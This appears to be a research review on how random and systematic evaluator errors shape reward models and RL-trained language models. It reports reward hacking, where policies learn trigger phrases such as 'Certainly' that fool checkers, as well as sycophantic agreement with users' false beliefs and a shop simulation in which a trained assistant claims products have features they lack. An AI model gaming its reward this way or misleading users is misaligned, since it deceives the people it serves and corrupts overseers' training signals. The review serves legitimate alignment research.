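In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) flipped labels in three datasets and tested the resulting reward models on clean labels. Ordinary training produced larger errors than any of the methods designed for noisy data. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.217 on one safety test when trained with the ordinary reward model, compared with 0.268 when trained with a reward model that had left out suspicious labels. Pan and colleagues attribute the difference to memorised noise.

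Their figures are also consistent with a large role for shrinkage. On a safety dataset, a standard correction for the flip rates cut the mean absolute error from 0.273 to 0.113, but the mean squared error only from 0.089 to 0.083. This would happen if ordinary training had pulled nearly all predictions towards the middle. The correction would then remove many moderate errors but leave a few large ones, which account for most of the squared error. The method that leaves out suspicious labels reduced the squared error further, to 0.057, so it probably also removed some wrong fits.

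Reward models do not memorise every label they are trained on. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF. On about 25% of the training pairs, the ten models on average still preferred the response the label rejected. Most of these labels were probably wrong. In a separate validation set, GPT-4 agreed with only 16% of the 500 labels that the reward models contradicted most strongly, and with 96% of the 500 they supported most strongly.

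Repeated training does not necessarily destroy what a reward model has learned from correct labels either. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained for five passes over a dataset with half its labels arbitrary still scored 0.757 on RewardBench, compared with 0.532 when all the labels were random. But benchmarks test fixed responses, and Tien and colleagues' robot experiments show that such tests can reveal little about a policy that searches for high scores.

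Which labels a reward model memorises also matters. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained 25 reward models on overlapping parts of two human preference datasets without flipping any labels. They compared how well the models predicted a label with and without training on it. On unseen pairs, the models relied on simple rules, favouring long responses and those that complied with the request. The models tended to predict exceptions correctly, such as a person choosing a brief answer or a refusal, only after training on those pairs.

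A flipped label often looks like such an exception. If the reward model memorises it as one, the error may affect only similar inputs, which a policy answering new prompts may seldom encounter. Flips that change how the reward model scores a whole class of responses, as in the recipe example, are more dangerous. Verhoeven and colleagues' method measures how much a model depends on having seen a pair, so it can't show how far the effect of a wrong label spreads.

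### Which effect is stronger

Noise weakens the pull of the true reward and leaves fixed errors that also pull on the policy. A simple calculation shows how the balance depends on the amount of data. Suppose the learned score is 1 − 2ε times the true quality plus a fixed error, both normally distributed, and that true quality has a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 0.2 with a large dataset and 1 with a dataset 25 times smaller. With β = 0.5, the closed-form solution for KL-penalised training gives:

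| Flip rate | True gain | KL divergence, large dataset | Share due to errors | KL divergence, small dataset | Share due to errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.08 | 4% | 4.00 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.80 | 10% | 2.72 | 74% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 50% | 2.08 | 96% |

With the large dataset, a flip rate of 0.4 removes 92% of the policy's movement, so the noise makes the policy conservative. With the small dataset, the same flip rate removes 80% of the true gain but only about half of the movement. Nearly all the remaining movement follows errors, so this policy is differently wrong.

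Optimising harder by halving the penalty β doubles the true gain in every row and quadruples the divergence. As long as the errors are bell-shaped and independent of quality, some of that divergence is wasted, but it never lowers true quality. Real errors are often larger for unusual responses, as the robots' were, and a weaker penalty lets the policy reach more of those responses.

With plenty of data and a strong penalty, shrinkage is therefore the main effect. Weakening the penalty recovers much of the lost gain, until the policy moves further than the data can support. With little data, errors account for most of the policy's movement even under a strong penalty, although the penalty keeps that movement small. Combining little data with a weak penalty is worst, because the errors can then outweigh the gain.

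Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' film-review experiment shows signs of both effects. With the flipped labels, plain DPO's average reward reached 0.93 after 200 steps, fell to 0.72 after 400, and later settled at 0.88. If shrinkage were the only effect, the reward should have approached a lower level steadily. The drop came before the policy had seen any comparison twice, so repeated exposure to the same wrong labels can't have caused it.

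## How much of real evaluators' error is random?

Only part of evaluators' error is random, and the share depends on who or what is evaluating. Many human errors are slips or matters of taste that vary from person to person. AI judges tend to repeat one another's mistakes, and a rule-based checker makes the same mistake every time the same format appears. Published noise rates rarely separate random errors from repeated ones, because most only measure how often an evaluator disagreed with another judge.

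### How to tell random errors from shared ones

When one person labels the same pair twice and gives different answers, the difference measures that person's inconsistency. Comparing several people's labels also reveals individual preferences. A labeller who always prefers bullet points will agree with their own earlier labels but not with everyone else's. Neither comparison can reveal a mistake that all the labellers make. To find such a mistake, developers need a better-informed judge or a known right answer, such as a checked proof or an experimental result.

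If two labellers make independent errors at the same rate ε, they agree on (1 − ε)² + ε² of the pairs. Agreement of 75% would then mean each is wrong about 15% of the time. The calculation fails if they share mistakes, because two people who are wrong in the same way count as agreeing.

Suppose every labeller records the opposite of their choice by mistake on 20% of pairs. They all prefer the better answer on 90% of pairs, but on the other 10% they all prefer the worse one because it contains a false medical claim that sounds right to anyone without training. The table shows how often the majority label is wrong.

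| Labellers per pair | Ordinary pairs | Misleading pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% | 26% |
| 5 | 6% | 94% | 15% |
| 25 | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | 10% |

Voting removes labellers' random errors but not the mistake they share. With 25 labellers, the dataset has far fewer errors overall, but on the misleading pairs it now favours the false claim almost every time. Agreement rates can't be used to detect this, since any two labellers agree on 68% of the ordinary pairs and 68% of the misleading ones.

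More refined ways of combining labels have the same weakness. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues) describes a method that estimates each annotator's reliability, infers the most likely true label and gives more weight to pairs with a strong consensus. This should help against careless annotators, but a mistake that everyone makes also produces a strong consensus.

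### What people get wrong

Several teams have examined HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human comparisons. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) compared its labels with the rankings of eight reward models that had scored highly on a public benchmark.

| Reward models that agree with the human label | Harmlessness pairs | Helpfulness pairs | All pairs |
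|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| 1 to 3 | 31% | 14% | 19% |
| 4 to 7 | 39% | 37% | 37% |
| All 8 | 22% | 42% | 37% |

Most of the reward models therefore contradicted about 26% of the human labels. To find out why, three new annotators judged 160 of the pairs and explained their choices. Unlike the original labellers, they could also answer that both responses were good or both were bad. Yeh and colleagues then sorted three groups of problem cases by cause:

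| Source of unreliability | All reward models and the new annotators contradict the label | New annotators call both responses bad | New annotators disagree with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mislabelling | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Highly subjective question | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds for the same criterion | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Harmful suggestions in both responses | 9% | 39% | 0% |
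| False or irrelevant content in both responses | 9% | 36% | 4% |

Only plain mislabelling resembles the random flips in the theory. In one case, a user asked for date ideas other than board games, and the original labeller chose the response that suggested board games again. The reward models unanimously rejected about 7% of all labels, so clear mistakes like this in that group make up at most 4 to 5% of the whole dataset. Other groups must contain some too, but obvious mistakes are probably a minority of the 26%.

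Subjective questions, criteria and thresholds account for 94% of the cases in which the new annotators disagreed with each other. These differences depend on who does the labelling, so they should average out if many people label similar pairs. But if a small team supplies most of the labels, the data consistently reflect that team's tastes.

When both responses in a pair were bad, the original labellers still had to pick a winner, and something like tone or length may have decided the choice. A reward model can't learn from such a label that the winner was also unacceptable.

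The eight reward models can also be wrong. According to Yeh and colleagues, reward models of this kind are typically trained on datasets such as UltraFeedback, whose labels come from an AI model, so the eight may share mistakes. Still, the new annotators agreed with the original label more often when more of the reward models did, which suggests that the committee is informative on average.

Other estimates depend just as much on the comparison. Pan and colleagues ran Cleanlab, which flags labels that contradict a classifier's predictions, on five common datasets.

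| Dataset | Source of labels | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

The range probably reflects the format of the data as much as the labellers. HH-RLHF and SHP record which of two responses won, while the other three datasets contain ratings of single responses. Pan and colleagues' classifier scores each response without the competing one, so a poor response that beat a worse one can look mislabelled. This may be why their figure for HH-RLHF is so much higher than the 26% from the committee, or the 25% that Wang and colleagues found with ten reward models trained on the dataset itself.

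Cleanlab can also miss errors. If labellers consistently favour long answers, a classifier fitted to their labels will learn to predict that long answers win, and the biased labels won't be flagged. A low estimated error rate could therefore mean that a dataset has few errors or that its errors are very consistent.

A better test for systematic error is whether mistakes correlate with some feature of the responses. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) divided the features of preference data into targets, which developers want to reward, and spoilers, which they don't. It then used regression to estimate how much each feature raised a reward model's score. Purely random labelling errors, averaged over enough data, should not teach a model to reward spoilers. The reward models tested, from the open-source project OpenAssistant, clearly rewarded targets but were also notably sensitive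 to spoilers. Some of that sensitivity may have come from how the reward models were built rather than from the labels.

*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* (2024) mentions that reward models often favor length and agreement with the user over factual correctness. It attributes this largely to annotators who lack the knowledge or time to judge accurately, or who have cognitive biases. Gaps in knowledge seem especially likely to cause shared errors, because most people without medical training will believe the same plausible but false medical claim.

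Human errors are also more common on difficult pairs. Xu and colleagues let the flip rate depend on how far apart the model scores the two responses, as well as on length and readability. If the estimated flip rate for a pair is exactly one half, the pair has no effect on training, and if it is higher, training favours the response that the annotator rejected. This pattern of error is assumed rather than measured, but unlike a single flip rate, it allows for an evaluator who is right on most pairs and still wrong more often than not on a particular kind.

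A pair can be difficult because the two responses are about equally good, in which case a wrong label does little harm. It can also be difficult because one response is much better for a reason that few labellers can see, such as a subtle gap in the other's proof. In that case many labellers will give the wrong label, and the error matters.

### AI judges make the same mistakes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested whether polling models from different companies cancels out the quirks of individual AI judges. The study used nine models from seven families. In the main test, the models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as the right answer.

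The judges were wrong on 28 to 36% of the items. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong together on about one item in 25,000. In fact, they were all wrong on one in 20. Kohli summarises the overlap with a standard formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel is equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes.

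Hard items could make even independent judges err together, so Kohli simulated independent judges whose error rates rose with disagreement among the human annotators. The majority vote of these simulated judges was right about 94% of the time. The real panel was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as its best member (71.8%). Difficulty explained only 7% of the shortfall, or 14% with finer difficulty categories.

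The errors also skewed toward contradiction. When all nine judges were wrong, they had called the sentences contradictory in about half of the cases, although contradiction was the right answer for only 16.5% of all items. Weighting the judges by accuracy, or estimating each one's pattern of errors, closed at most 11% of the gap, even with access to the right answers. The panel's unanimous answers were wrong 9% of the time.

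A majority of 100 people can be wrong too, and a third of the items came from the most disputed part of the dataset, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. The judges, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also no longer among the strongest models. But the overlap was just as large on RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two responses. The panel was right far more often on that test and still had only 2.0 effective votes.

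### Rules reject and models accept

Automatic checkers in pass-or-fail training err in more predictable directions. According to Gupta and Joshi, programs that compare an answer with a key err mostly by rejecting right answers. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers they accept are right, but they reject 7 to 14% of right answers on average. On general science questions, they reject 42 to 65% of right answers. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct.

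AI verifiers tend to accept wrong answers. On MATH-500, a rule-based checker had 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while an AI verifier had 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. Youden's index was therefore about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the AI verifier. If both made only random errors, the theory would predict slower learning with the AI verifier, but in the same direction.

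There are exceptions in both directions. One mathematics reward model accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of right ones. Unit tests are rules, yet they often accept faulty programs because they don't cover enough cases. An automated attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests on 28.5% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. Of the tests written by language models, 62% had the opposite defect and rejected the reference solution. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a checker's errors depends on what it tests and who built it.

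A rule-based checker gives the same verdict each time it is run on the same response, so it has no inconsistency to measure. Its errors come from identifiable features. Four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the key. In one configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures on the kinds of answer it should have handled. Another checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the right answer was 10,000 or more.

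AI verifiers also make systematic errors. When a response contained only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase, with no answer, Llama-3-70B accepted it as correct 81% of the time on average, and GPT-4o did so 15% of the time. A policy can learn to exploit these errors by producing such responses.

Errors also cluster on hard problems. One AI verifier, working without an answer key, rejected 49% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. The share of wrong answers it caught fell from 68% to 17% as the model that wrote them got stronger, so an error rate measured before training may not hold by the end.

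Several responses to one prompt often fail together too. In a study of rule-based checkers, the correlation between failures within a group of eight responses was 0.53, though some of that may reflect the prompt's difficulty. Experiments that flip the verdict on each response independently may therefore misrepresent these checkers. A checker that rejects all eight responses makes the group useless for training, but it doesn't penalise one right answer relative to the others.

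### When only experts can judge

Some work has neither an answer key nor a test suite. *TASTE*, a benchmark published by Baig, Joren and Benton in August 2026, covers one such task, judging proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience rated 135 proposals, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers rated each proposal alone, then discussed their ratings in pairs and revised them. They had about six minutes per proposal for reading and four for discussion.

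Before discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. If their errors were independent, each of them would be wrong on about 38% of the pairs. Discussion did not improve agreement overall, which was 49% afterwards. It helped only when researchers were strongly confident in their revised ratings, in which case they agreed 68% of the time. Requiring a gap of at least two points on the five-point scale raised agreement to about 80%, which fits the idea that researchers disagree mostly on close pairs.

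Little of the disagreement in the recorded discussions came from carelessness. In 17% of cases, one of the researchers had misread the proposal. Different expectations about what would work accounted for 23%, and different views on how much to value importance, tractability and novelty accounted for another 21%. A researcher who doubts that a technique will generalise will probably mark down every proposal that relies on it, so these differences are consistent within a person even if they vary between people.

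Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs with confident ratings and clear gaps, and estimated that an experienced researcher would match the labels 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60%. The lowest-scoring model matched about 41%, which is within the noise around 50% for so few pairs.

Suppose a developer trained a policy to write research proposals using the best model's verdicts. If the model's errors were random and the expert labels were correct, the flip rate would be 0.4, and robust DPO would need about 25 times as many comparisons as with clean labels. A judge with 50% accuracy would teach the policy nothing on average, and one whose true accuracy was 41% would favour worse proposals. These estimates are too pessimistic if the expert labels contain mistakes, because such mistakes pull every model's score towards 50%.

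But some of the models' errors were systematic. Changing the order of two proposals shifted some models' stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. A developer can cancel that effect by showing each pair in both orders. The models also gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the question behind them, although they had been instructed not to focus on this. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 affected pairs. If the question stayed visible, a model trained on the labels would learn to favor proposals that stick to the question, and it would learn this more reliably from more labels.

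The expert labels may contain shared errors too. Anthropic explains on its research blog that human judgement is the only ground truth for the tasks that are hardest to verify, so the team looked for cases where people agree. This filters out much of the random disagreement, but not the errors that experienced researchers share.

Measuring research by its results gives a different picture of the models. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) had AI models and 24 human experts design a series of experiments on fixed research problems, which the same coding agent carried out. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best expert attempts with less than half the computing time. Designing experiments is a different skill from judging proposals, so this doesn't show that the experts behind *TASTE* were wrong. Measuring results does provide a check that doesn't depend on expert opinion, but only for research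 that produces a measurable result within a few days.

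## What do models learn from systematic evaluator errors?

A policy can learn to produce whatever an evaluator wrongly rewards, so systematic errors can change the final policy as well as the speed of training. The effect depends mostly on whether the policy can reliably trigger the error. If it can, it will tend to do so until nearly every response earns undeserved reward. Otherwise, the error mostly weakens the training signal or makes it noisier, much as random errors do.

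### Planting errors in a perfect checker

The clearest evidence comes from a controlled experiment by Egashira and colleagues, who trained two open models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to solve arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program generates the problems and computes the answers, so the researchers could start with a perfect checker and insert one kind of error at a time. They could also track the perfect checker's score, called the oracle reward, alongside the reward the model received in training.

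Before training, both models answered about 20% of problems correctly. The researchers trained them for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. At each step, each model wrote four responses to each of 64 new problems. The researchers then measured the trained models' pass@1, the share of problems solved on the first attempt, on 500 further problems.

| Error in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
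|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects right answers that lack this marker | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
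| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, as the theory based on Youden's index J predicts, although OLMo had still not caught up after 500 steps with half its correct answers rejected. Consistent false negatives also did little harm, because a policy can learn to avoid them. When the checker rejected a formatting style, the policy dropped that style and then learned addition as usual.

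Accuracy improved even when the checker rejected nearly everything. In one test, the checker gave no reward for correct answers written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo padded its responses with repetitive English words that confused the language detector. These false negatives only delayed the rise in accuracy, but Qwen moved well away from its reference model, since it now answered English questions in Chinese.

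Consistent false positives did much more damage. With the "Certainly" error, the policy learned to open its answers with that word and then reasoned mostly correctly. Accuracy stopped improving because the checker now passed nearly everything. If 95% of responses contain the trigger, all four responses will pass in at least 81% of groups of four, and the policy learns nothing from a group with equal rewards. Egashira and colleagues call this a plateau. The checker that accepted near misses also caused a plateau, with almost every response earning a reward by about step 50.

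The policy has moved a long way from the untrained model, although the plateau in its accuracy looks like the restraint that random noise produces. If the untrained model opened 1% of its answers with "Certainly" and the trained one opens all of them that way, the KL divergence from the untrained model is at least log(100), or about 4.6 nats. The training reward is also close to its maximum, so a developer without the oracle reward would think the run had succeeded.

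The "Certainly" model could still add, but it had missed the training that would have made its right answers reliable. Given 16 attempts at each problem, Qwen solved 90.0% of the problems at least once, compared with 91.0% after clean training.

With "python" as the trigger, the policy did lose the ability. It learned to write what looked like Python code, which it could not run, and then state an arbitrary number as the result. Accuracy fell far below its starting level, which Egashira and colleagues call collapse.

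### Which triggers spread, and which do harm

In both cases the policy learned a whole way of answering that went with the trigger word, and the two ways of answering differed in how often they led to the right result. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

C(t) = average of A*(y) over the responses y that contain t

Here A*(y) is the advantage response y would receive from the perfect checker. Suppose two of four responses are right, so that right ones have an advantage of 1 and wrong ones −1. If the trigger appears in both right responses and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is 0.33. If it appears in both wrong responses and one right one, it is −0.33.

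To test whether this quantity predicts the outcome, they chose three-word phrases that OLMo already used in 5% to 15% of its responses. They then trained about 60 copies of the model, each with a checker that accepted any response containing one particular phrase. Four of the runs show the pattern:

| Phrase that earned a reward | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Final oracle reward |
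|---|---|---|---|
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to a plateau whether they were common or rare. These phrases are part of correct working, so the policy used them more as it learned to add, and soon nearly every response passed. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage caused a collapse if they were common at the start. The policy rewarded for "reason step by" ended up repeating its instructions, which contained the phrase, without giving an answer. When rare, phrases of this kind tended to disappear, and training went almost as well as with a perfect checker.

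A harmful phrase can disappear during training even when the checker rewards every response that contains it. Egashira and colleagues point out that right answers seldom contain such a phrase, so it becomes rarer as the policy learns to answer correctly. The benefit of using it also shrinks. When other responses are right 20% of the time, the phrase raises the chance of a reward by 80 percentage points, but when they are right 90% of the time, it adds only 10. If the phrase is rare to begin with, the policy may therefore learn to answer correctly before it learns to use the phrase.

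The phrases "Let me verify" and "reason step by" had almost the same conditional advantage, and their frequencies differed only about twofold, yet one run ended near the top and the other near zero. Each phrase had only one run, so luck may have affected some of these outcomes.

Some triggers are hard for a policy to learn to produce, even when doing so would increase its reward. When the checker accepted any response whose length fell within a certain interval, the policy usually failed to target that interval. The false positive rate then stayed below 30%, and training only slowed, as with random errors. But when the interval was wide or was around 300 tokens, which is about the length the policy converges to with a perfect checker, the false positive rate rose to around 50% and training began to resemble a plateau.

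### Why a low starting error rate is no protection

Suppose 5% of an untrained policy's responses contain code and are all wrong, while 21% of its other responses are right. A checker that accepts all code but judges all other responses correctly will at first pass only about 6% of wrong responses. It never rejects a right response, so J starts at about 0.94 and cannot turn negative later in training. The theory for random errors therefore predicts almost perfect learning. But a response with code always earns a reward, and one without code earns it 21% of the time, so training favours code and accuracy falls towards zero. The theory fails because it assumes that all wrong responses are equally likely to pass.

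A checker that makes fewer errors can train a worse model. Egashira and colleagues took the checker that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer and removed the errors on one side. Both models did worse with the new checker, especially OLMo. When the errors are on both sides, the right answer is still in the middle of what the checker accepts, but rewarding errors on only one side probably trains the model to aim too high or too low.

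The outcome also depends on the model being trained. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, never wrote "python" during training, so the error that had ruined the other models didn't harm it. With the "Certainly" error, it plateaued much lower than the untuned models. Accepting near misses made it collapse unless the tolerance was as small as one part in 10,000, perhaps because it could already produce nearly correct answers and had little to gain from getting them exactly right.

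Two systematic errors can also interact. When the checker rejected correct answers in English but accepted any answer containing "Certainly", Qwen switched to Chinese and so stopped using the English trigger, and its training was only delayed. OLMo kept writing in English and collapsed completely. No one could have predicted both results by auditing the checker alone.

### How often a trusted checker must step in

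Developers sometimes have a reliable checker that is too expensive to use all the time. Egashira and colleagues alternated the perfect checker with the faulty one to test whether occasional use would be enough. Where the faulty checker alone had caused a plateau, using the perfect checker for one step in ten mostly reduced it to a delay. With the "python" trigger, the same schedule only slightly slowed the collapse, and preventing it required the perfect checker on every second step.

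The trusted checker rarely removed the trigger. The policy usually learned to combine the trigger with correct reasoning, which passed both checkers. The faulty checker then passed every response, so all further learning came from the trusted steps. One trusted step in ten is enough when the faulty checker only causes a plateau, because the faulty steps do no harm in between. If it causes a collapse, the trusted steps have to outweigh the faulty ones, which keep pushing the policy towards bad answers.

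The pattern of delay, plateau and collapse held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a larger model, OLMo3-32B. But all of these runs used the same kind of arithmetic problem, and the researchers had designed the evaluator errors to be simple.

### Errors in real tests and answer keys

Errors in real checkers can't always be exploited with a single trick that works on every task. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied MBPP, a widely used set of short programming tasks with about three tests each, which let some wrong programs through. Zhang trained one group of models with the original tests and another with about a hundred stricter tests per task, keeping everything else the same. The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, trained for 400 steps with five seeds and no KL penalty.

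The leaky tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points compared with the strict ones but didn't make the models better at new tasks, where those trained with strict tests were ahead by 0.20 points (90% confidence interval −0.42 to 0.74). Both groups improved on their starting model. About 15% of rewarded programs failed the strict tests throughout training, and doubling the number of steps didn't increase that share, so the models were not learning to exploit the leaks.

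One reason is that the undeserved rewards seldom favoured wrong programs over right ones. When a group contained both a right program and a wrong one that passed, both got the same reward. Every passing program was a false positive in only 12% to 14% of the groups that had at least one. The wrong programs also had little in common. Zhang found 55 confirmed wrong programs for the task that leaked the most, and no two were the same. Unlike the word "Certainly", which works on every problem, a mistake that passes the tests for one task is unlikely to help with another.

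Roughly half of the programs counted as false positives were actually correct, because the strict tests were themselves faulty. The study also covers only small models and short training. A more capable model might learn habits that exploit weak tests in general, such as handling only the simplest inputs. In Zhang's main model, performance on new tasks with leaky tests improved slightly less after leaky training, but this result came from an exploratory analysis and did not clearly recur in two other models.

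A wrong answer key has a stronger effect because it rejects the right answer as well as accepting a wrong one. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems and replaced some of the right answers with wrong ones that the same model had produced earlier. Replacing 10% of the answers lowered accuracy by 1.5 points compared with a clean key. Accuracy fell steadily as the share grew, and replacing all the answers lowered it by 9.8 points. When half the key was wrong, five modified training algorithms did no better than ordinary GRPO. One of them was designed to correct for random errors, and it did no better even though the researchers gave it the true error rate.

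The policy easily reproduced its own mistakes. When every answer in the key was wrong, its average training reward was about 2.5 times as high as with a clean key, and its responses became shorter and less varied. Given several attempts per problem, it solved fewer problems than the untrained model did. The losses are gradual, probably because each wrong answer fits only one problem. A policy can memorise or rediscover that answer, but no single habit earns the reward on all the other problems.

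Shao and colleagues had earlier reported that the same model gained 24.1 points from training on its own wrong answers, but Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of those answers were right. With the right answers removed, the model did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in the expected format. The wrong answers may still have helped by teaching that format, but they don't seem to have taught any mathematics.

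Human errors can be as harmful as artificial ones. Zhu and Kang checked 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and found and corrected mistakes in 62% of them. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate after training on the original examples than on the corrected ones.

### When a model is the judge

Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which policies learned to produce the empty responses and stock phrases that some AI judges wrongly accept, but not in every run. In one study, half of the training runs on a set of mathematics problems collapsed. This fits the idea that a policy must produce one of these responses before training can reinforce it.

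In other experiments, researchers planted known biases in a judge that scored open-ended answers. Policies began to exploit six of the eight biases after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. They took longer to exploit biases that were less related to the task. A flawed judge can therefore look safe in a short training run.

A judge's overall accuracy is only a rough guide to what a policy will learn from it. Gupta and Joshi report that judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made a policy worse, while those with 92% or more improved it. If an 81% accurate judge made random errors at the same rate in both directions, J (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate) would be 0.62 and the policy should have improved, so the judge's errors must have favoured particular kinds of wrong answer.

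Most of this evidence comes from a narrow set of experiments. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Most of the tasks were mathematical, and few of the policies had more than 32 billion parameters. Because a policy's initial behavior determines which errors it can exploit, results from one family of models may not apply to others.

### Flattery

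Human evaluators have preferences that a policy can satisfy on almost any topic, such as a liking for agreement. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training will make a model agree more often with users' false beliefs. Suppose the reference model agrees with a false belief with probability p. Under the closed-form solution for KL-penalised training, this probability changes by

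p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over responses that agree, m₀ is the same average over responses that correct the user, and Z is the average over all responses. Agreement becomes more common whenever m₁ is larger than m₀. For a weak push, this just means that agreeing responses have the higher average reward.

If a reference model agrees 30% of the time and the reward model scores agreement 0.5 points higher than correction, training raises the share of agreeing responses to 54% at β = 0.5 and to 76% at β = 0.25. If the reward model favours correction by the same amount, the share falls to 14% at β = 0.5. The factor p(1 − p) has much the same role as the starting frequency of a trigger. If the reference model agrees 1% of the time, the share would rise to 2.7% at β = 0.5, so a model that is confident of the facts has some protection.

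Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour flattery. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, then had a model write 64 responses to each prompt that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on 30% to 40% of the prompts.

This difference in scores predicted the effect of best-of-n sampling. As n grew, agreement became more common on prompts where the reward model favoured it, while the model became more truthful on the other prompts. The model also agreed with false beliefs more often after PPO training than before it. The agreeing responses in the first test came from explicit instructions to agree, so the 30% to 40% figure may not hold for what models write without such instructions.

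A reward model that favours agreement on a third of prompts could still rank most pairs of responses correctly. Developers might therefore see a good accuracy score and a policy that is better on average, even though it has become more likely to confirm some users' mistakes.

### Length

Reward models also often give long answers higher scores, and policies trained on them write more. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary GRPO training on a reward model doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on a chat test from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A modified method that made rewards depend on length raised the model's score on that test from 77.2 to 92.8 while adding only seven tokens to the average answer, so the extra text was not needed for better answers.

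Suppressing one bias can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and a public reward model, and subtracted 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence. Its accuracy fell on open-ended factual questions and didn't change on multiple-choice questions. Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels.

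Lamparth and colleagues argue that the penalty redirected the policy towards other features that the reward model scores highly. The closed form makes this plausible, because removing a bonus for length leaves any bonus for sounding confident in place. The reason may also be simpler, since leaving out caveats is an easy way to shorten an answer. A length penalty could therefore make answers sound more confident even if the reward model gave no bonus for confidence.

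The usual check on such a correction would miss the problem. Developers typically confirm, on a fixed set of responses, that the corrected reward no longer depends on length and still ranks the responses well. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score from a fixed set can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or lowers true quality, even if the developer knows the true reward of every response in the set. The difference appears only in the responses that the newly trained policy generates. Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on such corrections and found none that reported the evidence needed to make this distinction.

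### Persuasion without accuracy

The most worrying possibility is that a policy learns to convince its evaluators of false things. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) tested this in a simulated shop, where an AI assistant advised customers who could see only the price of each product. The study compared Llama-3-8B before and after training for immediate user satisfaction, focusing on the cheapest product and a feature the customer wanted.

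| What the assistant knew about the feature | Claimed the product had it, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The model's claims became more favourable whatever the facts were. Liang and colleagues also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. These estimates changed much less than its claims did, so the training seems to have weakened the link between the model's beliefs and what it told customers. The shop is a severe test because a false claim pleases customers immediately and they cannot check it. Expert annotators with time to look up the facts would probably reward such claims less often.

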